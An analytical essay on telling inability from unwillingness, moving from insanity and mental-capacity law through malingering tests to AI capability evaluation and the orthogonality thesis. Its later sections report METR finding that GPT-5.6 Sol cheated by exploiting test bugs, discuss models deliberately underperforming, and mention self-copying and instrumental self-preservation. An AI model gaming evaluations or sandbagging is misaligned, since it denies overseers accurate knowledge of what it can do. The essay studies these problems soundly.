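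Doctors had testified that M'Naghten's delusion took away both his self-control and his sense of right and wrong. The trial judge asked the jury only about what M'Naghten knew, and the judges' rules, which English courts still apply, also leave out self-control. Mental Health Law Online's *M'Naghten's case* (2022) lists later appeals that cite the case, including *R v Keal* (2022). In *Keal*, the Court of Appeal upheld the conviction of a man who had attacked his relatives while psychotic, holding that the defence does not cover someone who knew his act was wrong but believed he had no choice.

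### Irresistible impulse and the Model Penal Code

Some American courts thought the M'Naghten rules too narrow. In *Parsons v. State* (1887), the Supreme Court of Alabama held that a person who knows right from wrong may still not be responsible if mental disease destroyed his power to choose between them and the crime resulted solely from the disease. Lawyers call this the *irresistible-impulse test*, although the compulsion need not be sudden. In England, *A Century of the McNaghten Rules* was still discussing the idea in 1944. Since 1957, English law has allowed a partial defence that reduces murder to manslaughter. Its present wording lists understanding, rational judgement and self-control separately.

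Some courts have asked whether the accused would have acted even with a policeman at his elbow. This test resembles Powers's method for finding out what somebody is controlling, which is to change the circumstances and see what the person does. But it would excuse very few people, since it wouldn't excuse someone who can wait ten minutes for a policeman to leave, and that person may still be unable to hold out all day. A court also can't repeat the crime with a policeman present to see what the accused would do.

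The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, wrote the *Model Penal Code* (1962) as a model for state legislatures. Section 4.01 covers both understanding and self-control. Under this section, a person is not responsible if mental disease or defect left him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform it to the law. (Legislatures could choose "criminal" instead of "wrong".) The word "substantial" meant that the loss didn't have to be total. Appreciating that conduct is wrong takes more than saying the right words, which Aristotle's drunk could do when he recited Empedocles.

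The section also excludes any abnormality whose only signs are repeated crimes or other antisocial conduct. Otherwise, a repeat offender could offer his past convictions as proof that he was unable to stop.

### After Hinckley

In March 1981 John Hinckley shot President Ronald Reagan and three other people, hoping to impress the actress Jodie Foster. At his trial in Washington, the court used the Model Penal Code's insanity test, and prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he was sane. The jury acquitted him in June 1982.

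That December, the American Psychiatric Association recommended that courts stop asking about self-control. It said that the line between an irresistible impulse and one the person did not resist was "probably no sharper than that between twilight and dusk", and that psychiatrists could say more about what a defendant had understood. It added that a test of understanding would also excuse most of the psychotic people whom a test of control would excuse.

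This argument concerns evidence and doesn't show that everyone who understands what they are doing can stop themselves. An examiner can ask a defendant what he believed, but even an honest defendant may not know whether he could have stopped himself. Past behaviour can help answer that question. A woman who has asked every shop in town to ban her has given some evidence that she can't simply decide to stop stealing. If the test drops self-control, this kind of evidence can't help her establish insanity, however strong it is.

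Congress took the association's side in the Insanity Defense Reform Act of 1984, which removed inability to control oneself as a ground for the insanity defense in federal courts. To qualify now, a defendant must have been unable, because of a severe mental disease or defect, to appreciate the nature and quality or the wrongfulness of his acts.

The act also made the defendant prove insanity by "clear and convincing evidence", and this may have mattered more. If jurors think there is a 40% chance that the defendant was insane, they should convict under the new rule. They should have acquitted under the old one, because a 60% chance that he was sane falls well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt. Henry Steadman and colleagues studied changes in state laws in *Before and After Hinckley* (1993), and found that California's return to a test like M'Naghten's made little difference to how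 often defendants pleaded insanity or succeeded.

### Kahler v. Kansas

Kansas went further and abolished the traditional insanity defence in 1995, according to SCOTUSblog, a news site about the US Supreme Court. Defendants could argue only that mental illness had prevented them from intending the crime. The Equal Justice Initiative's *Supreme Court Holds States Can Modify Insanity Defense* describes the case that tested this law. James Kahler killed his estranged wife, her grandmother and his two daughters in 2009, and was sentenced to death. His lawyers argued that the Constitution forbids punishing people who are not morally to blame.

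In *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against the defendant. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that due process does not require a state to excuse people who could not recognise that their crime was morally wrong. She noted that judges in Kansas could still take mental illness into account at sentencing.

In his dissent, Justice Stephen Breyer imagined two men who each kill someone because of mental illness. The first thinks the victim is a dog. The second knows the victim is a person but thinks a dog ordered the killing. Kansas would acquit the first, who did not intend to kill a person, and convict the second, who did. Breyer saw no moral difference between them. In his paper *Kahler v. Kansas* (2020), the law professor Laird Kirkpatrick wrote that the decision had badly weakened the courts' long-standing distinction between the "bad and the mad". But the ruling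 sets only a constitutional minimum, so states can still use broader tests.

### The Mental Capacity Act

Civil courts use a different test to decide whether someone is competent to make a decision, such as whether to have an operation. English lawyers call this competence *mental capacity*. Under section 3 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which applies in England and Wales, a person is unable to make a decision if he can't do any one of these things:

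- understand the relevant information, including the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each choice
- retain it for long enough to decide
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, whoever claims that a person lacks capacity must show that this is more likely than not. Under section 1, an unwise decision does not by itself show incapacity.

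The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* call this a "functional" test, meaning it assesses how the person makes the decision. Someone who can repeat every fact about an operation has met only part of the test. EVR, the accountant with the frontal-lobe injury, could list the consequences of a choice and still not know what to do. If he had to choose between two operations, he might understand and remember everything his surgeon said but be unable to use or weigh it.

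But the Act doesn't require people to deliberate well. Someone who could weigh the risks but prefers to toss a coin still has capacity. An assessor who sees no sign of weighing therefore has to work out whether the person can't weigh the risks or has chosen not to.

This difficulty arose in the Court of Protection's *Heart of England NHS Foundation Trust v JB* (2014). JB was a 62-year-old woman with paranoid schizophrenia who refused to let surgeons amputate part of her leg. One psychiatrist was not convinced that JB had weighed the evidence, because she played down the danger and said she would rather not think about it. The judge, Peter Jackson, replied that people commonly cope with unpleasant choices by avoiding them or changing their minds, and that courts should not ask more of JB than of anyone else. He required only a broad, general understanding. BioEdge's *UK woman wins right to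 refuse life-saving amputation* reports that he upheld her refusal.

### Re C

The Act's test developed partly from *Re C*, which Mr Justice Thorpe decided in October 1993 (reported in 1994). *The Right to Choose* (1994) describes the case in detail. C was a 68-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia who had spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. Doctors had recognised his illness while he was in prison for stabbing a woman he used to live with.

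In September 1993 C developed gangrene in his foot. A surgeon thought C would soon die without an amputation below the knee, and put his chance of surviving with milder treatment at 15% at best. C said he would rather die with two feet than live with one, but he agreed to antibiotics and an operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital would not promise never to amputate, so his solicitor went to court.

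C believed that he had had a great international career in medicine and had never lost a patient. He was convinced that God would not let him die. He also had delusions of persecution, but there was no evidence that he blamed the staff for the state of his foot.

The judge asked whether anyone had shown that C's illness prevented him from sufficiently understanding the "nature, purpose and effects" of the amputation. According to The Independent's *Patient can refuse treatment*, the judge divided decision-making into three stages: taking in and remembering the information, believing it, and weighing it to reach a choice. He concluded that C had done all three and ordered the hospital not to amputate, then or later, without C's written consent.

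The judge's finding that C believed the information "in his own way" is the hardest to accept, because it is unclear how C could believe both that he might die and that God would prevent it. An outside psychiatrist thought C didn't really believe the medical information, and couldn't tell whether this was because of C's illness, his ordinary convictions or both. The best answer is probably that C's choice did not depend on expecting to live, since he said he would prefer death to losing the foot.

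University Hospital Southampton's *Delusions erode capacity* describes a contrasting case, in which paranoid beliefs made a man known as TS resist having a pacemaker. He would not agree to it until his persecutors stopped, and because they were imaginary, he might never have agreed. The court held that he lacked capacity to make this decision and that doctors could fit the pacemaker.

### Must a patient believe the doctors?

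The Act's test of capacity does not ask whether the person believes the information, but judges kept treating belief as necessary. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, by a barrister who took part in the case, explains how the Court of Appeal corrected this in 2024. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was a fully conscious 19-year-old with a fatal mitochondrial disease. She did not believe her doctors, who agreed that she was near death, and she wanted to try an experimental treatment abroad. About five weeks before she died, a judge held that she lacked capacity, reasoning that she could not use or weigh information that she did not believe.

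Her parents appealed, and the Court of Appeal set the finding aside. Disbelief may be evidence that a patient can't understand or weigh what doctors have told her, but it does not settle the question. The first judge had also given too little reason for rejecting two psychiatrists' view that Sudiksha had capacity. One of them thought her belief was false but not a delusion, because people she loved and trusted shared it. Diagnostic manuals make a similar exception for beliefs that are ordinary in a person's culture.

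The reasoning that the Court of Appeal rejected has some force. If a patient gives no weight to what every doctor tells her, it is fair to ask whether she is able to weigh it. But a patient's choice may not depend on whether she agrees with her doctors about the odds. Sudiksha wanted to "die trying to live", and someone who thought the treatment had a 1% chance of working might have made the same choice.

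In *CT v London Borough of Lambeth* (2025), the Court of Protection took a similar approach to patients whom clinicians describe as lacking insight into their condition. It held that capacity is a legal concept distinct from the clinical concept of insight, so a person may lack insight and still have capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, insight and professional cultures* (2025) calls the case in many ways a companion to Sudiksha's.

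### Do assessors agree?

Some of the doctors who assessed JB thought she lacked capacity, while others thought she was making an unwise decision. One psychologist assessed her in the morning and again in the afternoon, and reached opposite conclusions.

Researchers often measure such agreement with a statistic called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two assessors each find that 80% of patients have capacity, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 90% of the time, κ is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement.

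Assessors agree very well when they use a structured interview called the MacCAT-T, which covers understanding, appreciation, reasoning and the ability to express a choice. Bilanakis, Vratsista and colleagues (2013), in *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, tested it on 39 psychiatric inpatients and found agreement of 0.93 to 1 on each item, using a statistic related to kappa. In *Functional mental capacity, treatment as usual and time*, trained psychiatrists assessing secure-hospital patients reached a kappa above 0.946, but they interviewed patients jointly and so scored the same answers. Ruth Cairns and colleagues (2005) ran a harder test, in which two people interviewed 55 psychiatric inpatients separately, up to a week apart. Their yes-or-no judgements still agreed well, with a kappa of 0.82.

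Agreement can be much worse when assessors rely on their own idea of competence. Daniel Marson and colleagues (1997) showed five physicians videotaped interviews with healthy older people and with patients who had mild Alzheimer's disease. The physicians agreed 98% of the time about the healthy people but only 56% of the time about the patients, which was little better than chance (kappa = 0.14). Courts are most likely to see difficult cases like those of the patients.

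High agreement between assessors shows that the result of a test of how someone decides need not depend heavily on who gives it, but the assessors could still all be wrong, since they can share a prejudice.

### Why not judge by results?

A test based on results would avoid some of these disagreements, because a court can more easily check whether someone lost his savings than whether he weighed the risk. Such a test might also identify people like EVR, who do well in an interview but badly at home. The official code of practice for the Mental Capacity Act partly supports this approach, stating that repeated unwise decisions that put someone at serious risk may call for a closer look.

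But the result of one decision is weak evidence of how the person made it. If we treat C's conviction that God would save him as a forecast of 100%, he gets a perfect Brier score of 0 for surviving. The surgeon who gave him a 15% chance gets 0.72, which is very bad. Yet the surgeon may have been right about the odds, since an event with a 15% chance happens about one time in seven. Sudiksha's forecast was wrong, and the law presumes that she had capacity too. Doctors also usually need to know whether they may operate before anyone can see the result.

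A court would also have to decide which results are good. The surgeon in C's case said that amputation itself carried a 15% risk of death. Take the chance of surviving as 85% with amputation and 15% without it, and assume that C would keep both feet if he survived without it. If life with two feet is worth 1, death is worth 0 and life with one foot is worth v, amputation is the better choice when

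0.85v > 0.15, or v > 0.18

Most people would probably put v well above that and choose the operation. C said he would rather die than lose a foot, which puts v below 0. A court that called his choice incompetent because it risked his life would be replacing his value for v with its own. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, objected in 1995 that judging capacity by outcomes "penalises individuality and demands conformity".

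Asking whether a patient agrees with her doctors would not be enough either. In JB's case, a psychiatrist cited her rejection of an amputation through the knee as evidence of incapacity, but the hospital had dropped that plan by the time the psychiatrist gave evidence. Another doctor wrote that there was a "window of opportunity" because JB had become cooperative and signed a consent form. The judge warned that doctors might find a patient capable when she accepted their advice and incapable when she refused.

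Judging people by their diagnosis would be no better. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, a review of 30 publications, includes evidence that patients can keep the capacity to decide about treatment despite partial impairments. People with no psychiatric diagnosis can also lack that capacity. *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy* reports that 28 of 114 older people with blood cancer showed some degree of incapacity in a structured interview.

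Even when a patient lacks capacity, a court may refuse to impose the treatment most likely to keep him alive. Law & Religion UK's *Can a patient who lacks capacity refuse medical treatment?* (2015) describes Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a severely infected leg who heard the voices of angels and the Virgin Mary. His schizophrenia, unlike C's, took away his capacity to decide about amputation. Doctors expected him to die without surgery, possibly within days. The legal scholar Lucy Series (2016) reports that the judge, Peter Jackson, who had also decided JB's case, met Mr B and gave great weight to his wishes. The judge ruled that amputating against Mr B's will was not in his best interests.

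## How can a tester tell "cannot" from "does not"?

If a patient only shrugs when a psychiatrist asks him to compare the risks of two operations, he may be unable to weigh them or may not want to. A clear comparison in his own words would be much better evidence that he can weigh them than the shrug is that he can't, because few people could produce such a comparison by accident.

In most tests, passing is stronger evidence of ability than failing is of inability. Suppose an examiner thinks a pilot is as likely as not to be able to bring a ship through a narrow channel. A pilot who lacks the ability gets through by luck 1% of the time. One who has it gets through 60% of the time, since he may be tired, misunderstand the instructions, see no reason to bother or be using a faulty chart. If the pilot gets through, the probability that he has the ability rises from 50% to 98%. If he doesn't,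 it falls only to 29%. Failure is more informative once the examiner has ruled out other explanations. If a skilled pilot would get through 95% of the time with rest, clear instructions, good pay and a correct chart, a failure under those conditions lowers the probability from 50% to about 5%.

An AI model's wrong answer can also have several causes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) mentions unstable output, ambiguous wording and software that misreads the answer. It calls a single failed item "an observation rather than a diagnosis" and defines a capability as a stable pattern across groups of similar questions.

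### Does one success prove ability?

The philosopher Anthony Kenny described a hopeless darts player who hits the bullseye once and can't do it again. Many philosophers say she never had the ability, because the throw wasn't under her control.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, disagrees about single throws. He imagines Susie, a five-year-old who hits the bullseye about once in 1,000 throws, and asks how likely it is that she will be able to hit it when she throws at three o'clock. The natural answer seems to be 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer should be zero, since she certainly has no control. Mandelkern concludes that anyone who tries to do something and succeeds was able to do it on that occasion.

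Another of Kenny's examples makes this harder to accept. Someone who draws from a face-down pack will certainly get a red or black card, but Kenny denied that she is able to draw a red card on request. On Mandelkern's view, she was able to draw a red card if she tried for one and happened to get it.

An examiner usually doesn't need to settle this dispute. Examiners normally want to know about a *general* ability, such as being good at darts, and both sides agree that one success doesn't show that. A few more trials will usually show that a player like Susie lacks the general ability, as they would with a lucky forecaster.

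### Would the agent succeed if it tried?

Philosophers have long looked for a definition of ability that separates it from willingness. The best-known proposal, with roots in David Hume, is the *conditional analysis*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it in this form:

S has the ability to A if and only if S would A if S tried to A.

A pilot on holiday meets this condition because he would bring the ship in if he tried, but a deckhand who has never steered doesn't, even if he is willing to try.

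Keith Lehrer published a counterexample to the conditional analysis in 1968. He imagined having such a horror of small red sweets, perhaps because they look like drops of blood, that he could never choose to take one. If he did choose to, he would succeed, because nothing is wrong with his hands. The analysis therefore implies that he can take one, although the horror makes it impossible.

A good golfer who misses an easy putt presents the opposite problem. She tried and missed, so it is false that she would have succeeded if she had tried, but she is surely able to make easy putts. A defender of the analysis can reply that it concerns only *specific* ability, meaning whether she was in a position to make that putt at that moment, and that she lacked this but kept her general ability.

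Lehrer's example has proved harder to handle. Christopher Peacocke suggested that the agent's trying must also be a realistic possibility, which excludes a permanent horror of red sweets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) objects that the horror might be a passing mood. Trying would then be a realistic possibility, but the person still can't take a sweet while the mood lasts.

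In 2017, Mandelkern and colleagues proposed that an agent can do A if there is some "practically available" action that would result in A if the agent tried it. They didn't explain what makes an action practically available, so it remains unclear why taking a sweet is available to most people but not to Lehrer's sufferer. Kearl and Wallace object more generally that conditional theories assume the ability to perform basic actions, which is part of what they should explain.

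Romy Jaster's "success view" (2020) is closer to what testers do. On a simplified version of this view, someone has an ability if she succeeds in a high enough proportion of the relevant situations in which she intends to. The golfer passes because she makes most easy putts, which a tester can check by asking her to putt again. But the tester could offer Lehrer's sufferer the bowl a hundred times and never see an attempt.

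### What counts as trying for an AI model?

It is harder to tell whether an AI model is trying, because it isn't clear that the model wants anything. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis without assuming that models have wants. In their version, a model "tries" to do a task if its output is best explained as directed at that task. The model has the capability if, under some set of test conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries.

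Harding and Sharadin also suggest a practical test of whether a model is trying to do a task. If a model is adding two numbers, its answer should change if the tester changes one of the numbers, but not if they only reword the question. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever he asks, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer 57 is correct, but the model would also give it for 24 + 34, so it wasn't adding.

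In 2019, McCoy and colleagues used a similar method to expose less obvious shortcuts in BERT, a language model from Google. BERT scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but largely by using simple rules, such as answering yes when the two sentences shared enough words. It did worse on examples designed to make those rules give the wrong answer.

A tester who follows Harding and Sharadin's procedure discards every answer on which the model wasn't trying and calculates the success rate for the rest. If a model tries on 62 of 100 sums and gets 60 of them right, its success rate is 97%. If it tries on only three and gets them all right, its rate is 100%, but three sums are too few to support a general claim about its ability to add.

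A misunderstanding can still mislead the tester. Suppose a model misreads its instructions and adds 1 to every total. It answers 58 for 23 + 34 and 59 for 24 + 34, however the questions are worded. By the practical test it is trying to add, and because every answer is wrong, a hasty tester might conclude that it can't. But the model could hardly produce these answers without being able to add. Using Harding and Sharadin's definition, the tester can instead conclude that the model hasn't tried the intended task, because "adding the numbers and then adding 1" explains the answers better than "adding the numbers". The tester should then explain the task again.

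Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone won't always settle what a model is trying to do, and that researchers may have to examine its internal workings.

Harding and Sharadin think that training a model to refuse harmful requests usually changes how often it tries to comply, not whether it would succeed if it tried, because unusual prompts or a little further training can bring the behaviour back. If the training worked so well that no prompt could make the model try, they think we would want to say that it had lost the ability. But it might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, as with Lehrer and the sweets.

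Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring how "practically available" an action is by the probability that the model will perform it. This gives testers a number for something philosophers had left vague. The drawback is that what the model *can* do then depends partly on what it is likely to do.

### Below-chance scores and feigned memory loss

Psychologists have a type of memory test in which doing very badly is evidence of ability. An examiner shows someone 50 pictures, then 50 pairs that each contain one old picture and one new one, and asks which picture in each pair is old. A person who remembers nothing has to guess, and will get about 25 right. The probability of getting exactly k right by guessing is

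P(k) = C(50, k) / 2⁵⁰

where C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 50. Adding these probabilities for every k from 0 to 15 gives about 0.003, so only about 3 in 1,000 people who were guessing would score 15 or lower. Such a score suggests that the person recognised many of the old pictures and chose the new ones instead.

*A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* describes how Pankratz, Fausti and Peed used forced-choice testing in 1975 to find out whether a young patient's deafness was genuine. The patient had repeatedly sought compensation for his disabilities. *A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores on tests of effort the best determinant of malingering (faking or exaggerating illness for gain).

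A score of 25 doesn't show whether someone remembers the pictures, because people who remember nothing score about 25 on average, and so do people who remember every picture but answer at random.

Most people who fake don't score below chance. When researchers asked students and prison inmates to fake impairment, only 11% scored below chance on a forced-choice test. Among 470 patients in the United States and Canada, nobody scored below chance on either of two forced-choice memory tests, although some performed no better than chance and failed at least two checks of effort. Among people involved in lawsuits over mild head injuries, 3.4% either scored significantly below chance on one effort check or failed three.

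The rate of below-chance scores also depends on the test. Greve, Binder and Bianchini's *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (2009) compared three tests in 1,032 people who reported brain injury, toxic exposure or chronic pain. Sections that seemed harder produced more below-chance scores, perhaps because people who are faking think they have a better excuse for failing them. Using several tests also caught more people than using one.

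But more tests also make it more likely that an honest person will get a very low score by chance. Someone guessing has about a 3% chance of scoring 18 or lower on a 50-question test. Over three such tests, the chance of scoring that low at least once is about 9%.

Examiners disagree about how low a score must be to count as below chance. The usual limit is a 5% probability of scoring that low by guessing, but Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for 20%. On a 50-question test, this would raise the cut-off from 18 to 21. If someone recognises every picture and chooses the wrong one 60% of the time, the lower cut-off would flag them about 34% of the time and the higher one about 67%. The higher cut-off would also flag about 16% of people who were guessing.

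That would be a serious risk if many honest people had to guess at every answer, but probably few do. Among the 470 patients, over 95% of those who passed every check of effort had perfect scores. Examiners can therefore also check whether a score is lower than people with genuine memory problems usually get. A score of 25 may look suspiciously low by that standard, but it doesn't show that the person knew the answers.

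Even a score of 5 doesn't prove dishonesty. Someone who thinks the examiner wants them to point to the *new* picture will get nearly everything wrong while trying their best.

### Prompts, tools, training and repeated attempts

AI testers usually try to measure a system's ability by getting the best performance they can out of it. But a system might underperform deliberately, and a tester who saw only its score could mistake this for inability.

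Suppose model A tries a type of task 40% of the time and succeeds on 90% of those attempts, while model B tries 90% of the time and succeeds on 40%. Both score 36%. If a better prompt makes both models try every time, A's score rises to 90% and B's to 40%. Harding and Sharadin think that putting solved examples in the prompt works partly by getting a model to try the right task. They suggest that asking it to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is trying.

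Tools can raise scores too. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication may make none with a calculator. Whether the calculator is part of the agent is largely a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays the same in every test as part of the model, and whatever testers vary as a condition of the test. The choice matters when scores depend on the surrounding software, as they did with ARC-AGI-3's two harnesses.

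Further training is harder to interpret because it can create an ability as well as reveal one. Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained model as a new one. But if a model needs very little training to show an ability, they count that as indirect evidence that the original model already had it. Similarly, a pilot who needs only an afternoon's refresher course probably knew the harbour already.

Repeated attempts can make an even bigger difference. If a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts is

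1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A model that scores 5% may have a 5% chance of solving each problem, or it may always solve one problem in 20 and never solve the others. In the second case, 50 attempts at each problem will still give it a score of 5%. Repeated attempts also help only if someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer can run 50 versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a doctor can't give a patient 50 diagnoses and wait to see which was right.

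A model given enough attempts may solve a task by luck. Someone who guesses blindly at a four-option question 50 times is almost certain to pick the right option at least once. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) guards against this by counting a task as within a model's capability only if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt is above a set threshold. Tasks below the threshold include some that the model sometimes solves and others that it has practically no chance of solving. If the chance per attempt is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is only about 0.5%.

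The relevant figure depends on how people will use the system. A shipowner with one ship needs to know how often the pilot succeeds on the first attempt. A bank worried about password guessing needs to know how often a guesser would succeed within the number of attempts it allows.

Anyone interpreting a score therefore needs to know how the tester obtained it. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists the main details, including the system's exact version, its settings and tools, the prompts, and any limit on computation or queries.

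### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR, a nonprofit research group that tests AI systems, reports a measure called the *50% time horizon*. Its researchers give a system software tasks and estimate how long each would take a skilled person. They then fit a curve showing how the system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it doesn't measure how long the system can keep running.

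Half of attempts at tasks of that length fail, so the horizon for reliable work is much shorter. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that it had detected more cheating from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. Its estimate of Sol's horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

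| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The same runs can produce very different results depending on how the tester scores cheating. Suppose a system attempts 20 tasks that would each take a person 16 hours. It solves 6 properly, cheats on 8 and fails the other 6. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those attempts (6 out of 12), and 70% if cheating counts as success. Its 50% horizon would therefore be below, equal to or above 16 hours, respectively.

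Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, measures how often the system does the task within the rules. It doesn't measure how often the system could have done so, because a system that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success measures how often the system can pass by any means. Discarding attempts that involved cheating would give a fair estimate if the system cheated on tasks at random, but it might cheat mostly on tasks it finds difficult.

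METR doesn't consider any of the three results a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. The results depend on which attempts METR identifies as cheating and how it treats them. METR also thinks the prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the confidence interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The estimate of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

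Even 11.3 hours is long compared with METR's original tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%.

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest estimate would put Sol far ahead of both, so the ranking also depends on how METR counts cheating.

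Later measurements don't settle the matter. Metavert read METR's data file on 6 October 2026 and found that the last update logged on METR's page was from 8 May, before the Sol report. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that limited capacity may delay some measurements and make METR skip some models. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a forum post about the newer model, gives a rough range of 8 minutes to an hour, but this is for work without written reasoning on a different set of tasks, so it isn't comparable with Sol's figures. Astra also scored near the maximum on those tasks, which made its limit hard to estimate.

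### What would show that a system can't do something?

A tester can sometimes tell from how a system is built. If a model can read only ten pages at a time and has no way to store notes, it can't compare page 1 of an unfamiliar book with page 300, however good the prompt.

The tester usually has to rule out other explanations for a failure one at a time. A claim of inability is fairly strong if the system fails on many similar tasks, even with varied prompts, suitable tools and some further training, and if there is good evidence that it understood the tasks and was trying. The claim is stronger if the system also fails on easier versions. Even then, the claim covers only the methods the tester used, and someone with better tools might later get the same model to succeed.

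Transcripts of a system's work can also help. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that transcripts still contained evidence of capability when a benchmark had become too easy for its scores to separate models. In some fields, the evidence was in the models' reasoning and tool use but not in their messages. The transcript of a failed attempt might similarly show whether the model misunderstood the task at the start or nearly finished it.

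A tester can also argue that a system's measured ability is far below what a dangerous task would require. METR did this with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model. It estimated a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. The estimate fit the existing trend, and METR knew of no change to the model's design or training that would make it much riskier. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on earlier ones in terms of automating AI research or copying itself and operating outside human control.

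METR couldn't rely on a measured margin of this kind for Sol, but it still judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible. It based this judgement on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. OpenAI has an interest in the result, and its lawyers and communications staff had to approve the report, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. The trend is useful evidence, but it can't rule out that one model has jumped ahead of it. METR may well be right about Sol, but it had better evidence for its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

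## Does ability show what an agent will do?

METR was trying to find out what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. A company that plans to give Sol access to its network also needs to know what Sol will do there. A longer time horizon doesn't show this, because a skilled agent could still act against the company's interests.

Ability does set a limit. If a deckhand can't steer, the owner needn't ask where he would take the ship.

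### Hume's finger and Bostrom's thesis

David Hume gave the classic argument that good reasoning doesn't determine a person's aims. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), he held that reason can only discover what is true, for example that fire burns. A desire doesn't describe anything, so no truth can contradict it. Reason can correct a desire only indirectly, by showing that the thing desired doesn't exist or that the chosen means won't work. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

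The standard formula for a rational choice separates the two in the same way. The agent picks the action a that gives the highest value of

Σ P(o | h, a) U(o), summed over every outcome o

An agent's choice depends on both its prediction, P, and how much it wants each outcome o, written U(o). Suppose one channel gives a ship a 90% chance of reaching port and a 10% chance of running aground, and another gives 60% and 40%. A pilot who values arrival at 1 and grounding at 0 scores the channels 0.9 and 0.6, and takes the first. A saboteur with the opposite values scores them 0.1 and 0.4, and takes the second. Both would publish the same forecasts and earn the same Brier score.

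The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this idea to machines in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). By "intelligence" he meant skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. A highly intelligent machine might have counting grains of sand or calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal.

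The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which are likely. A particular way of training machines may still favour some goals over others. Bostrom also argued that capable agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. He called this *instrumental convergence*. A pilot wants enough fuel whether he is heading for the port or the cove. Ability may therefore help an observer predict some of an agent's intermediate steps, but not its final goals.

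### Does full understanding bring aims with it?

Some philosophers reply that an agent who understood everything could not want just anything. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows that the agony will be his and how much it will hurt, and he makes no mistake about how to get what he wants. Hume would have to say that the man's preference is merely unusual. Parfit thought it irrational, because what agony is like gives anyone a reason to avoid it.

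Thomas Nagel went further in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that someone who sees himself as one person among others who are equally real must recognise that their pain gives him reasons to act too. If he is right, an indifferent agent has failed to understand something, and it should become less indifferent as it understands the world better. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) made a related argument against Bostrom. They argued that a machine that could outwit people at everything could presumably also reflect on its goals, and that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrower skill at finding means.

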